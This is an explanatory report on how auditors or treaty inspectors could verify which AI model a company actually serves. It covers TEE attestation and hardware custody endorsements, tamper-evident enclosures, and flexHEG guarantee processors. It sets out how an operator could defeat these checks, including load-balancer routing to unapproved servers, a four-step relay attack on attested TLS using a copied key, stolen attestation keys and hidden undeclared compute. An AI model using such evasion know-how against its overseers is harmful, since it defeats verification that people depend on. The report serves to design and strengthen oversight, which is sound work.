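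As of early 2026, customers could not yet rely on PCIe link encryption. According to Gu and colleagues, the notes for Nvidia's version 590 driver listed only bounce buffers as supported on Hopper and Blackwell, and Linux received its first support for link encryption and device authentication in February. Nertney and Mandakolathur point out that any PCIe switch between the processor and the GPU must also support the encryption.

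Trusted I/O would help against an owner, but only to a limited extent. It would remove the bounce buffers and much of the software that now determines what to encrypt. An interposer on the PCIe link would capture only ciphertext, and the operator could not secretly replace the GPU that the virtual machine had accepted. The processor keeps tables of which device may access which memory. If these tables are in main memory, an auditor would want to know whether DDRop's dropped writes could corrupt them.

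Trusted I/O would not stop the fraud that TEE.fail demonstrated. The processor would authenticate the GPU, but the auditor would still learn the result from the processor's quote. An operator with a stolen Intel key could sign a quote that falsely reports a trusted connection to a GPU in another room.

A natural next step would be for the GPU to authenticate the processor as well and include its identity in the GPU's quote:

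Q_GPU = Sign_GPU(F ‖ n ‖ H(c))

where c is the processor's certificate. The operator could no longer reuse a quote from a GPU that was honestly connected to another machine, since that quote would contain the wrong certificate. But someone who has stolen the processor's key could use it to impersonate the processor to any GPU, and the GPU would sign the expected value of c. Any tie that depends on the processor proving its identity fails once the operator has that key.

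The alternative is to rely less on the processor. Wang and colleagues describe a procedure, based on research on Huawei's AI chips, in which the parties to a computation set up keys directly with the attested accelerator. The host needs no TEE and handles only encrypted data, while the accelerator checks both the code and the order in which it runs. Graphcore's chips can also work without a TEE on the processor. Such a design would make an interposer in the server's main memory much less useful, because that memory would hold neither the keys nor the unencrypted weights.

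That procedure protects the parties from the host, but in the running example the host and the model's owner are the same company, which would hold the keys and could load any model it liked. For the auditor, the accelerator would therefore have to hash the weights itself and include the hash in its quote. It would also need to hold the private key for users' connections, or the operator could keep one accelerator loaded with the approved weights just to answer the auditor. The auditor's conclusion would then depend on the accelerator's identity key, its closed firmware and the difficulty of opening its package. Those have a better public record than Intel's server memory, but far fewer researchers have tested them.

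## Which machine is answering, and who vouches for it

An operator can deceive the auditor without physically opening a server. Suppose it runs a hundred eight-GPU servers. Ten hold the approved weights, with confidential mode on and every GPU properly attached, while the other ninety serve a compressed copy with confidential mode off. The operator uses the ten to answer the auditor's requests for quotes and sends most of the public's questions to the ninety. The signing keys are secret, the measurements are true, and the GPUs are the ones that attested, but the fourth premise, that users' answers come from the attested machine, is false.

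The operator could commit this fraud just by changing settings in the load balancer, the software that distributes incoming requests among servers, and could easily pass it off as a mistake.

### Tying a quote to a connection

Web services encrypt their traffic with a protocol called TLS. A connection begins with a handshake, in which the user's software and the server agree on a shared secret and derive encryption keys from it. The server also signs part of the handshake with a private key, and a certificate ties that key to a web address. Users can therefore confirm that they have reached the operator, but not which of its servers they have reached.

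Attested TLS fills this gap with the public key p in the quote Q. The matching private key stays inside the confidential virtual machine. The user's software checks the quote as the auditor would, then confirms that the server can sign with that private key. One of the ninety servers could pass along a quote from one of the ten, but it couldn't produce the signature.

If only the auditor makes this check, the operator can recognize the auditor's account or network address and route its requests to the ten good servers, so users have to check too. Gloria Z points out that an auditor's check is very similar to what a user's software already does in private AI services, whose customers want proof that the company can't read their prompts. Designers of these services also aim for "non-targetability", which means that whoever routes the requests can't single out one user and send them to a compromised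 machine. The auditor needs assurance that the operator can't single it out and send it to a good one. A public log of approved software versions helps, because everyone's software can refuse a version that is missing from the log.

Even a few hundred random checks would make it risky for the operator to use unapproved servers. If 1 percent of connections went to unapproved servers and 500 random connections included the check, the chance that all 500 would pass is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent. This assumes that the operator can't tell which connections will include the check. If only careful users request a quote, the operator can send them to approved servers and everyone else to unapproved ones. So all users' software should request a quote, even if only some of it verifies the reply. Verification is fast enough to do every time. Measurements by Sakurai imply that verifying an Intel quote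 takes about 14 milliseconds, not counting the time to produce and send it.

A harder problem is that most people use an app or web page that the operator wrote. That software could skip the check and still show a padlock. The auditor would have to examine the app as well as the server, or rely on business customers who connect with their own software.

The auditor also has to read the approved server software for anything that forwards questions elsewhere. Gloria Z notes that a prompt may pass through several servers. If a gateway outside the TEE decrypts the prompt first, the operator can choose a different model there. If the approved virtual machine only relays prompts to one of the ninety servers, the user's connection is correctly bound to that virtual machine, but a different machine generates the answer.

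### Diverted and relayed connections

In February 2025, Sardar, a security researcher at TU Dresden, reported on a mailing list that a draft standard for attested TLS failed to authenticate the server, even if attestation itself were perfect. The problem is now known as a diversion attack. Sakurai describes two machines that run identical software and have identical measurements. An attacker redirects a connection meant for one machine to the other, and the user's check still passes.

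A hospital would have good reason to worry about being diverted to a second machine, because that machine might be on the attacker's workbench with an interposer attached. For the auditor, the diversion is harmless if the second machine really runs the approved model. It matters only if the machine's quote is false, for instance because the operator produced it with DDRop or a stolen key. To guard against a false quote, users' software needs to check that the machine is on a list of those allowed to answer, as well as checking the measurement.

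Relay attacks affect the auditor more directly. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) used ProVerif, a program that searches protocols for attacks, to model seven ways of tying a quote to a TLS handshake. They found that all seven let an attacker make a user accept a quote from a different machine. One of the seven combines the user's nonce with the server's public key, as Q does. Systems that use this combination include Contrast, from the German company Edgeless Systems, and Meta's private AI service for WhatsApp.

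In the running example, the attack would go as follows:

1. The operator obtains a copy of the private half of p from an approved server and puts it on an unapproved one.
2. A user connects to the unapproved server and sends a nonce.
3. The unapproved server passes the nonce to the approved one, which returns a genuine quote containing p.
4. The unapproved server hands over the quote and signs with the copied key.

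The user's software finds a fresh quote for the approved software and a matching signature, and the unapproved server answers the question.

SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes diversion and relay as one attack and omits that a relay attack requires a leaked key, which affects how serious the result is. Sakurai argues that a well-built system is safe from relay attacks while its keys stay secret, and that a leak would normally require physical access, so users are protected if a trustworthy organization keeps the machines. That reasoning doesn't help the auditor, because the operator has physical access and TEE.fail has already extracted private keys from OpenSSL inside an AMD confidential virtual machine.

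Keys can also leak without physical access. Sardar and colleagues list poor random numbers, a copied or rolled-back random number generator, and sabotage during setup as possible causes. On some AMD Zen 5 processors, a faulty random-number instruction could return values that weren't random enough and still report success. If a virtual machine generated its key from such values, the operator might be able to guess it. The quote wouldn't show this, because the chip signs p without checking how the software generated it.

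Vendors have taken the finding seriously. The main vulnerability has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, and by September 2026 Sardar and colleagues had counted 14 published advisories for this family of designs. They compare these scores with lower ones for hardware attacks and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison doesn't help an auditor much, because TEE.fail, which the chip vendors exclude, has no score.

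The repair is to attest after the handshake and include something that only the two ends of this connection know. In simplified form, the server sends

Q′ = Sign(M ‖ n ‖ H(s))

where s is a value that both ends derive from the connection's shared secret. An operator who relays has two connections, one with the user and one with the approved server, and they have different secrets. The approved server will sign the hash of its own secret, which won't match the user's. A stolen copy of the private half of p is then no longer enough. Privasys, one of the affected vendors, switched to attestation after the handshake on September 4, 2026. Sardar and colleagues considered Contrast and Meta's service still vulnerable that month.

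*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes another design that keeps the quote tied to the handshake. The quote would attest that the server's contribution to the connection's shared secret originated inside the protected machine. The service's ordinary web certificate stays separate.

An auditor should require a binding to the current connection, since it stops both the load-balancer fraud and the relay. It doesn't stop an operator that can sign false quotes with a stolen attestation key, because that operator can write any value of H(s).

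### Machines that nobody declared

Users can check only the machines they connect to. An operator could also keep servers that outsiders never connect to, and use them to train a model or to run one for its own staff. No outsider would then request an attestation quote from those servers.

In her account of verification for AI treaties, Gloria Z calls the missing property completeness, an upper bound on the computing power that a company's declarations leave out. She gives an example of a datacenter with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, where 1 percent of the capacity does undeclared work. That is 100 GPUs, or about a dozen eight-GPU servers. Together they perform 10¹⁷ operations a second, so they would reach 10²⁴ operations in

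10²⁴ / 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds ≈ 116 days

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose fellowship funded her work, sets its "strict threshold" at 10²⁴ operations. The calculation assumes that the GPUs run at full speed around the clock. At 40 percent of that speed, the same run would take about 290 days, which still fits between two yearly audits.

Better attestation doesn't reveal machines that send no quote, because a quote shows only that the machine that sent it is running approved software. An operator with 10,000 GPUs could honestly attest 9,900 of them every minute and never disclose the other 100. To find those, the auditor needs a count of the chips from another source, such as sales records or an inspection of the building.

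Declared machines can also do undeclared work if the operator shuts down the approved virtual machine at night and starts another. This is easier to catch because the approved software generates a new key p each time it starts, so an auditor who requests quotes often will see either a gap or a changed key. Legitimate restarts look the same, so the operator would have to log and explain them.

### What a quote leaves out about custody

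The fifth premise is that someone other than the operator can vouch that nobody has opened the machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* separates three layers that people often confuse. Isolation and memory encryption protect a running program, attestation identifies the program, and a custody endorsement states who controls the hardware and that it is protected from tampering. Processor vendors supply isolation and attestation, but someone else must supply the endorsement.

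The essay, whose author works at Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses TEEs, illustrates the gap with Google's cloud. Google publishes the firmware that its confidential virtual machines start with. The author could download it, boot it on a server in a basement, and get a TDX quote that looks exactly like one from a Google datacenter, because a quote identifies the chip but not where it is or who has it.

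### Intel's ownership endorsement

*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a July draft from three Intel employees, proposes a signed statement that a particular server belongs to a named owner. The statement contains the server's Platform Instance Identity (PIID), the owner's name (preferably a web domain), and the dates between which the statement is valid. The PIID is a string of 16 or 32 bytes that also appears in the server's PCK certificate. A verifier checks the quote as usual, then compares the PIID in the statement with the one in the certificate. If they match, the verifier reports the owner's name, and whoever relies on the quote decides whether to trust that owner.

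The owner, or someone acting on the owner's behalf, can sign these statements. Intel does not sign them. The draft therefore distinguishes the owner from the issuer and warns that an endorsement is only as trustworthy as its signer.

The scheme is at an early stage. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post on Intel's support forum, Benny_Intel announced the first version of a tool that extracts the identifiers from quotes and certificates. The draft covers only Intel's SGX and TDX. AMD has a narrower scheme, in which it issues a signing key to each registered cloud company, and a quote signed with that key shows which company's cloud produced the quote. According to Sakurai, AMD doesn't appear from its documents to offer this to other organizations.

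A factory reset gives the server a new PIID. Bronk and colleagues recommend one whenever a server changes hands, because the old endorsement no longer matches the machine after the reset. The essay on permissionless TEEs also describes the reset as a way to recover from key theft, since quotes forged under the old identity will fail when checked against current endorsements.

The draft has no way to revoke a single endorsement, and Intel's tool makes endorsements valid for five years by default. Suppose the operator copied the key before the reset and kept the old endorsement. Both carry the old PIID, so they still match, and the endorsement may be valid for years more. A verifier that accepts any unexpired endorsement would accept the forgery unless Intel had revoked the old certificate. The auditor should insist on endorsements that last weeks instead of years, or keep its own record of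 each server's current PIID.

A hospital that trusts Microsoft can use endorsements to refuse machines that Microsoft doesn't own, but endorsements are of almost no use to the auditor. If the AI company signs a certificate saying it owns the eight-GPU server, the certificate only confirms that the company being audited has physical access to the machine.

Separating the issuer from the owner looks more promising, because a neutral party could sign. However, the format allows only one claim, the owner's name, so an inspector couldn't use it to state that a server was in a particular cage or that the inspector sealed it on a certain date. According to the draft, issuers who need to say more should publish their own format.

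Sakurai's TEE Anchor is a simpler version of the same idea that also works with AMD and Arm processors. An organization signs an ordinary certificate for each chip's identifier and can revoke it without waiting for the manufacturer. The extra check takes about 5 milliseconds. Sakurai excludes attackers who can physically reach the organization's machines from the threat model, reasoning that the organization is responsible for its own security. The operator in the running example is such an attacker, so TEE Anchor would help only if someone else ran it.

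### Witnesses and a second chip

The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group made up largely of blockchain companies, keeps a registry for cases where the owner's own signature isn't enough. According to zkVerify (2025), one of its members, the registry links the identifiers of Intel and AMD chips to the facilities that house them. Several members check and sign each entry, and nobody can change an entry alone. The alliance's specification has three levels:

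- At Level 1, human witnesses confirm that a particular chip is under a particular provider's control.
- Level 2 adds cryptographic evidence from a second security chip in the server.
- Level 3 adds continuous monitoring.

When the essay on permissionless TEEs appeared, only Level 1 was operating and the public could not yet query the registry. The essay's author objects that visiting every processor doesn't scale. That is true for volunteers who want to serve a worldwide network, but less so for a regulator. A datacenter with 10,000 GPUs has about 1,250 eight-GPU servers and, at two processors each, about 2,500 processors. At ten minutes per processor, ten witnesses could finish in a little over a week.

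Level 1 of these schemes best fits the auditor's problem because the people who vouch for the machine don't own it. Its weakness is that the operator has the machine unwitnessed for all but one day of the year.

Level 2's method, Data Center Execution Assurance, comes from *Proof of Cloud*, a paper that shares the alliance's name. The method relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip separate from the processor. A TPM records measurements of the software that starts on a server and signs them with its own key. The cloud company certifies the key, so a TPM's signature can show that the server belongs to that company.

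The hard part is proving that the TPM and the confidential virtual machine are in the same server. Without that proof, an attacker could run the virtual machine on a server at home, relay the TPM requests to an honest server in the cloud, and present the two signatures together. The paper calls this a mix-and-match attack.

On a rented server, its defense begins with Intel hardware measuring the startup software and recording the result in the TPM. The TPM releases a second signing key only if those measurements are correct. The confidential virtual machine then puts a hash of the public half of that key into its own quote. The verifier also compares the startup measurements that appear in both the TPM's statement and the quote. Getting a signature from a TPM chip takes about 550 milliseconds, according to figures Sakurai cites. The prototype uses Intel TDX because AMD's SEV-SNP doesn't record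 measurements after launch in the same way.

All of this protects against a tenant or administrator who controls the server's software but cannot touch the hardware. The paper treats the datacenter as a disinterested third party that would not tamper with its own servers. In the running example, the operator would issue the TPM's certificate itself and could unsolder the chip or tap its wires. The method would then prove that a machine is in a building the operator controls.

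The design also assumes that nobody can forge the processor's quote. An operator with a stolen Intel key could rent an uncompromised server from a cloud company, start the approved software there, collect a genuine TPM statement, and then forge a matching quote for its own server. The TPM would not expose the forgery, but checking the quote against a list of the processors that belong in the cloud company's datacenter would.

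### A list of accepted machines

The simplest of these measures is a list of the operator's declared servers, which works even when the owner is the suspect, as long as someone else maintains it. The auditor records the servers' identifiers and rejects quotes from any other machine, which confines a stolen key to the machine it came from. Rezabek and colleagues had already suggested that cloud companies publish such lists.

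The list also removes much of the owner's advantage from buying spare chips, because a key from an unlisted chip is useless. The operator can still practice on spares, but it has to carry out the real attack on a listed server, which may be in use and under observation. The auditor should add servers to the list only after a supervised reset.

WireTap's discoverers advised blockchain networks not to let arbitrary machines join as trusted nodes. According to the essay on permissionless TEEs, every network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already had admission controls beyond attestation or added them.

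A list cannot show that the listed machines are intact. If the operator can open one without being seen, it can extract that machine's key or fit an interposer, and the result will still pass as a listed machine. So someone also has to guard the machines against tampering.

### A landlord who is not the operator

An AI operator could place its servers in someone else's building. The landlord would control the doors, hold the keys to the cages, keep the visitor records and escort the operator's technicians. It would also sign a certificate for each listed machine and withdraw it if anybody opened the machine without permission. There would then be some basis for assuming that the datacenter is disinterested, an assumption that fails when the operator owns the building.

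Secret Network already relies on a cloud provider in this way. Microsoft signs a statement that a confidential virtual machine is running in its Azure cloud, and Secret Network lets machines with that statement join without individual approval. Other machines must be on an approved list or be approved by a vote. Flashbots objects that providers issue these statements in proprietary formats, so a verifier has to learn each company's system separately. This adds work for a network that uses dozens of hosts, but very little for an auditor checking one datacenter.

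The landlord would have to watch the operator's technicians closely, because a physical attack can take no longer than an ordinary repair. The essay on permissionless TEEs gives times of about 15 minutes for TEE.fail and under 45 for WireTap. Servers with eight GPUs break down often enough to give the technicians regular reasons to visit. If the landlord's own staff did the repairs, the operator would never need to be alone with an open machine.

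A landlord that rents its whole building to the AI company may not be neutral, because its income depends on keeping that tenant happy. A large hosting company with thousands of customers would lose less if one tenant left, and a scandal would hurt it more. The auditor could also write the terms so that the landlord owes a duty to the auditor and pays a penalty for a false certificate.

Under a treaty, a domestic landlord offers much less protection, because the state under inspection can order the landlord to cooperate. The essay cites national security letters, which the US government uses to demand records while forbidding the recipient to mention the demand. It reports more than 11,000 of them in 2023. These letters don't authorize anyone to open a server, but a government determined to break a treaty could pass a law that does. An inspector from the other side would be harder to coerce.

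The same essay observes that when several operators run the same workload, one honest operator is enough to expose a false result. The auditor can apply a similar idea to custody by accepting a machine only if a landlord, an inspector and an outside witness have each signed to vouch for it. If each signer had an independent one-in-ten chance of being corrupt, the chance that all three were corrupt would be one in a thousand. These figures are only illustrative, and the calculation would not hold if a single government could pressure all three.

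### Back to trusting people

Confidential computing was supposed to replace trust in people with trust in hardware, so a scheme that relies on a signature from the company that houses the machine looks like a retreat. A reader of the essay on permissionless TEEs objected in the comments that its first half explains why nobody should trust TEEs, while its second half recommends trusting a few cloud companies. The reader asked whether the argument was "TEE doesn't work, we should just trust GCE/Azure/AWS?"

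The author replied that the two halves fit together because current TEEs fail when the attacker has physical possession of the machine, and an endorsement from a well-guarded datacenter addresses that failure. The author conceded that the approach concentrates trust in a few companies and does nothing about governments that can compel those companies. *TEE engineering Part 1*, an older essay by the same author, already acknowledged that users of cloud attestation must trust the provider not to tamper with the hardware.

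People have to be trusted again, but with much less. A landlord has to vouch only that nobody opened certain machines. It doesn't need to see the weights, read users' prompts or understand the inference software, and a false certificate achieves nothing unless the operator also attacks the hardware. To deceive the auditor about which model it serves, the operator needs an accomplice or has to get past the custodian unnoticed. Without attestation, the auditor would have to trust the operator's own account.

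Attestation also makes the custodian more useful. A custodian who watches a server all year can testify that it stayed shut, but cannot tell which model it is running. The attestation quote identifies the model, provided that the custodian was present when the key was created and has watched the machine ever since.

An operator that builds its own datacenter has no landlord, so the auditor could require it to hand control of the cages to an outside firm, much as a company under investigation may have to accept a court-appointed monitor. A company that needs a license to operate would probably agree, but a state might regard a foreign custodian in its most advanced datacenter as a greater threat than the cheating the treaty is meant to prevent.

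## Hardware that shows or resists tampering

An operator that won't let an outside firm control its server room might still agree to put each server in an enclosure that records or reacts to any attempt to open it. This would give the auditor some of the assurance that a custodian gives. An enclosure around the whole machine would also block every interposer attack published so far, because the memory sockets would be inside it.

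Since the 1990s, makers of bank security equipment have built enclosures that show or resist tampering. Makers of game consoles have spent about as long protecting their machines from tampering by buyers. An AI server gives off far more heat than either kind of device, and technicians need to open it more often.

### Resistance, evidence and response

People use "tamper-proof" for three different properties. A tamper-resistant device is hard to get into. A tamper-evident device is built so that opening or altering it leaves a trace an inspector can find. A tamper-responding device detects intrusion and erases its keys or disables itself. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes responses ranging from erasing the secrets stored on a chip (zeroization) to permanent self-destruction.

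Suppose the operator in the running example takes one server out of service on a Friday evening, reports a failed power supply, and has until Monday to copy the attestation key.

If the server is only tamper-resistant, with a welded case and hard resin over the circuit boards, the operator will probably succeed in tampering with it. Resin hinders someone who has only a few minutes at the rack, but an owner with a workshop can spend a whole weekend removing it and then return the server to its rack without the auditor seeing anything unusual.

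An operator who breaks into a tamper-evident server still gets the key but leaves a broken seal. The auditor will accept forged quotes until they find the broken seal at the next inspection. Inspectors must also be able to see the evidence. According to Entrust's *Physical Security*, the manual for a line of key-storage devices, the resin inside the nShield Edge would count as tamper-evident if anyone could inspect it, but the sealed outer case hides it.

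If the server is tamper-responding, opening the case trips a sensor and the server erases its attestation key. It can then no longer sign attestation quotes, which the auditor notices without visiting. The operator can try again on another server from the auditor's list, but if one attempt in ten succeeds, about nine listed servers will stop attesting before one does. The operator can improve those odds by rehearsing on unlisted spares, so the enclosure has to resist an attacker who has practiced.

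### Sensors, fingerprints and shields

The usual sensor is a mesh, a long conductor folded back and forth across the inside of the enclosure. A drill that cuts or bridges the conductor changes its resistance or capacitance, and a monitoring circuit then erases the keys. The circuit needs a battery, because the operator can unplug the server. It also has to treat a dying battery as an attack, or the operator could wait for the battery to run out. Petrie and Aarne list further sensors for radiation, lasers, voltage, temperature and the rate at which temperature changes. They suggest letting many sensors trigger the response independently, so that the others still work if an attacker disables one.

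Another method avoids storing a key at all. Two chips made to the same design differ slightly, and a physically unclonable function (PUF) turns those differences into a secret. A common version uses SRAM, a type of on-chip memory. When an SRAM cell powers up, tiny imbalances between its transistors decide whether it settles at 0 or 1, and most cells settle the same way each time. The chip reads a few thousand cells and computes

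k = H(correct(w))

where w is the pattern it read, "correct" repairs the cells that came up differently this time, and H is a hash function. The key k doesn't exist while the power is off, so an attacker who scans the unpowered chip won't find it.

An SRAM PUF does not stop the owner from opening the server, because the pattern in the silicon survives. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that this kind of PUF does not protect the rest of the chip against tampering. The auditor would want a PUF in the enclosure instead. The device measures the electrical properties of the enclosure's mesh and derives its key from them, so cutting the mesh destroys the key, and the design needs no battery or alarm circuit.

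The correction step is the weak point because readings from a mesh drift with temperature and age. The device has to tolerate small changes, and a very fine drill might cause a change small enough to be tolerated. Petrie and Aarne add that deriving the key can take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks, whereas an active sensor can respond in about a millisecond. The key also has to appear on wires and in registers when the chip uses it, and a well-equipped laboratory may be able to read it there. Designers can place those wires where nobody can reach them without first breaking the PUF.

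Radio signals can be used to monitor the inside of a case for tampering. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) describes a system in which a transmitter sends a signal through the enclosure and a receiver records the response, which depends on the position of everything inside. The system raises an alarm if the response deviates too far from a stored reference. The method suits servers because it works even if the enclosure has openings. Petrie and Aarne caution that the published detection tests used only metal probes.

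Jan Götte and Björn Scheuermann built a prototype that uses inertial sensing to detect tampering. A mesh spins around the protected computer, and an accelerometer triggers an alarm if the mesh slows down. The mesh can be coarse and cheap because an attacker would have to get through it while it is moving. Nobody seems to have tried this with anything as heavy as an eight-GPU server.

None of these sensors helps much once a laboratory has the bare chip. Manufacturers usually mount fast chips face down, so the side with the wiring faces the package and the back of the silicon is exposed. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, which lets specialists observe or disturb transistors through the back. A mesh in the chip's wiring doesn't prevent this because it covers only the front.

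On November 12, 2026, AMD announced a shield for the back of the main chip in its Versal TR (tamper-resistant) devices. The shield is a second chip, full of sensors, bonded across the entire back of the main one. The device will not start if someone has damaged or removed the shield. TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems* carries the press release, which also describes a second detector for the voltage glitches used in fault attacks.

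AMD sells these chips for embedded uses such as defense systems, industrial equipment and networking, not as datacenter GPUs. The fastest performs up to 369 trillion 8-bit operations a second, less than a fifth of an H100's 1,980 trillion. AMD expects samples in the second half of 2027 and production in the first half of 2028. Still, AMD evidently has customers who will pay for protection against much harder attacks than the memory interposers it puts out of scope for its server processors.

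### Hardware security modules

A hardware security module (HSM) is a small computer that stores cryptographic keys and uses them on request without revealing them. Banks use HSMs to check customers' PINs. Banks don't fully trust their own staff with the keys, and card networks don't fully trust the banks, so an HSM has to resist tampering by people with physical access to it.

IBM's 4758, a card that plugged into an ordinary computer, set the pattern in the late 1990s. It had a mesh embedded in resin, a battery, and memory that lost its secrets when the mesh broke. In 1998 it became the first device to reach the top level of FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware.

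The current version, FIPS 140-3, has four levels. Level 3 requires a strong, tamper-evident enclosure and a device that erases its secrets when someone opens a cover or door. An owner with enough time could avoid triggering the erasure by cutting through the enclosure wall. Level 4, the only level that addresses the operator in the running example, requires the device to detect penetration from any direction and to protect itself against abnormal voltage, abnormal temperature and attempts to induce faults.

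Level 4 devices have a good public record, but there are very few of them. Petrie and Aarne counted four on sale in April 2025, from IBM and a company called Private Machines, and knew of no public break. However, in 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of Cambridge University extracted keys from an older IBM device, the 4758, by sending its banking software a sequence of permitted commands. The mesh didn't detect the attack because it involved no physical tampering. IBM corrected the software, but auditors who examine only the enclosure would miss this kind of flaw.

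The record also contains little about states, whose laboratories don't publish. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Security Priorities* that the designers of FIPS 140-3 did not explicitly include nation-state attackers in its scope. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available today, though they find the cost per device hard to estimate. That cost matters because a state might be willing to spend a million dollars to open one server, but not to open a thousand servers at that price.

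The product nearest to what the auditor needs is the ENFORCER SRX1, a complete server. HashiCorp's partner listing *Private Machines* describes it as the first cloud-ready server certified to Level 4 of the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, and says outsiders can't reach the data even with physical access. The server shows that the approach works for something larger than a plug-in card, but a general-purpose server gives off much less heat than eight GPUs.

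### Game consoles

A console maker sells the machine cheaply and earns its money on games, so it wants the machine to run only software it has signed. Every customer is a potential attacker with unlimited private access to the machine, which puts the maker in a position close to the auditor's.

The original Xbox went on sale in November 2001. Within months, Andrew Huang, then a graduate student at MIT, had read its secret startup key by tapping a bus between two chips. The security of Sony's PlayStation 3 held for about four years. In December 2010 the group fail0verflow showed that Sony had reused a number that should have been different for every signature. This mistake exposed the company's signing key, and a perfect enclosure around the console would not have prevented it.

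Microsoft designed the Xbox One, released in November 2013, on the assumption that its owner would attack the hardware. Its startup code went unbroken for more than twelve years, until Markus Gaasedelen demonstrated an attack on the original model in March 2026 using precisely timed voltage glitches. Microsoft can't fix the startup code in consoles it has already sold, because the chip stores that code in read-only memory.

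Twelve years of resistance to tampering would be more than enough for AI hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* says accelerators are used for around three years and suggests that this turnover limits the damage, since attackers would have to start again with each generation. However, the comparison with consoles makes the hardware look more secure than it is. Console hackers are mostly hobbyists who publish their successes, so breaks are announced soon after they happen. An AI operator could fund a professional team and would keep the result secret.

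### A guarantee processor inside an enclosure

The most developed proposal for AI hardware is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. The August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* starts from the premise that governments can impose safety rules effectively only if they can be sure nobody will manage to break them. Petrie and Aarne worked out the engineering options.

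Petrie and Aarne's design has two parts. A guarantee processor observes what the AI chip is doing, checks it against agreed rules and signs a certificate of the result, without disclosing the model. A secure enclosure stops the owner from interfering with either chip. The two parts are separate partly so that different parties can design and build them.

The guarantee processor can be much simpler than a GPU, so its designers can publish everything about it. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be fast enough to recheck the work of one of the 192 main processing units on a Blackwell chip. To guard against a hidden backdoor, inspectors could scan a random sample of the processors and compare them with the published design. Alternatively, each accelerator could carry three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and act on the majority answer.

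In the strongest version, called an interlock, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor. With Nvidia's attestation, the auditor has only the CPU's quote as evidence of which weights the GPU received. An interlock could hash the weights on their way in and sign the hash itself, so an operator with a stolen Intel key could no longer pair a forged CPU quote with genuine GPU quotes.

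Data that crosses the enclosure's boundary needs encryption, so the boundary's position affects how much computing power encryption takes. For an H100, Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the PCIe traffic would take about 0.5 percent of the chip's computing power, the NVLink traffic 3 percent, and the traffic to its high-bandwidth memory 11 percent. An enclosure around the whole server would keep the NVLink and memory traffic inside, so neither would need encryption.

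Petrie and Aarne think the network interface controller, the card that connects a server to the datacenter network, is the component outsiders could most easily turn into an interlock. Operators can already swap this card for another company's, and it encrypts traffic at high speed. AMD's Versal TR might also work, since it combines programmable logic with tamper sensors and AMD lists datacenter networking among its markets.

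But in the running example, only the users' questions and the answers would pass through a network card, because the eight GPUs load their weights from a disk in the same server and exchange intermediate results over NVLink. The card could also read GPU memory directly, although Petrie and Aarne warn that a skilled attacker might falsify readings that travel through several other components. An auditor could instead require a sealed server with no disk, which would have to fetch its weights through the card. Current cards handle 100 gigabytes a second, so the 554 gigabytes of Kimi K2's weights would arrive in under six seconds.

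### How long it would take

Chipmakers could build the guarantee processor into new accelerators, or someone else could add it to existing ones. Building it in gives better security, because signals that stay within a chip are hard to alter. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to change all the leading designs. Older chips would then remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI. The new hardware would therefore displace the old 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers start, or between the middle of 2030 and late 2034 if they started in December 2026.

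That range depends on installed computing power continuing to grow about 2.3-fold a year, because slower growth would keep older chips important for longer. It also describes the development of frontier models, which isn't quite the auditor's concern. A regulator could require the new hardware in an operator's declared servers as soon as it went on sale. But chips too old to train a frontier model can still serve a compressed copy of one, and may be able to long after 2034. Serving a compressed copy is the fraud in the running example.

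Retrofitting would be quicker. Petrie and Aarne think a team could adapt existing seals, locks and sensors into a tamper-evident enclosure for datacenter accelerators within one to three years, with 2 to 10 person-years of work. An open-source guarantee processor would take 10 to 40 person-years. But an owner can more easily separate an added component from the chip it is meant to monitor.

Prototypes are still modest. One flexHEG prototype infers what an accelerator is doing from precise measurements of its power use. The company TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware, and jonathan h, who was recruiting engineers for it, wrote that the product prevents nanometer-scale modifications to AI chips. Ansari rates flexHEG as still needing research and development, and notes that nobody has published how much performance would drop if all of a chip's traffic were routed through a second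 processor. The think tank IFP has proposed a three-year, about $30 million public program to produce a prototype that works in realistic conditions.

Researchers also disagree about whether two rivals could ever both trust a guarantee processor. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of ways to verify a chip's design and manufacture, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Owners can't patch flaws in a chip's design or manufacture after installing it. Cankaya and colleagues therefore monitor the datacenter's cables with equipment that doesn't rely on any jointly trusted processor. Their objection is strong for a treaty but weaker for a domestic auditor, who already trusts Intel or Nvidia not to cheat on the operator's behalf.

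### The secure weight module

Gekker and colleagues describe a more radical device, the secure weight module, which would store a model's weights and do all the computation on them inside a single tamper-resistant boundary. They interviewed more than 20 specialists about priorities for AI security, and the module came eighth in importance.

Today's confidential GPUs depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. The proposed module would have no operating system, drivers or general-purpose instructions. It would accept a question and return an answer. Write-once storage would hold the weights, and fixed pathways would keep them from leaking into the area that holds inputs and outputs. A separate monitor would check that the chip performed only valid operations.

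Gekker and colleagues want the module to lose less than 10 percent of performance, and they think it is probably several years from production. They cite leading firms' estimates that the tamper resistance alone would take 18 months to four years.

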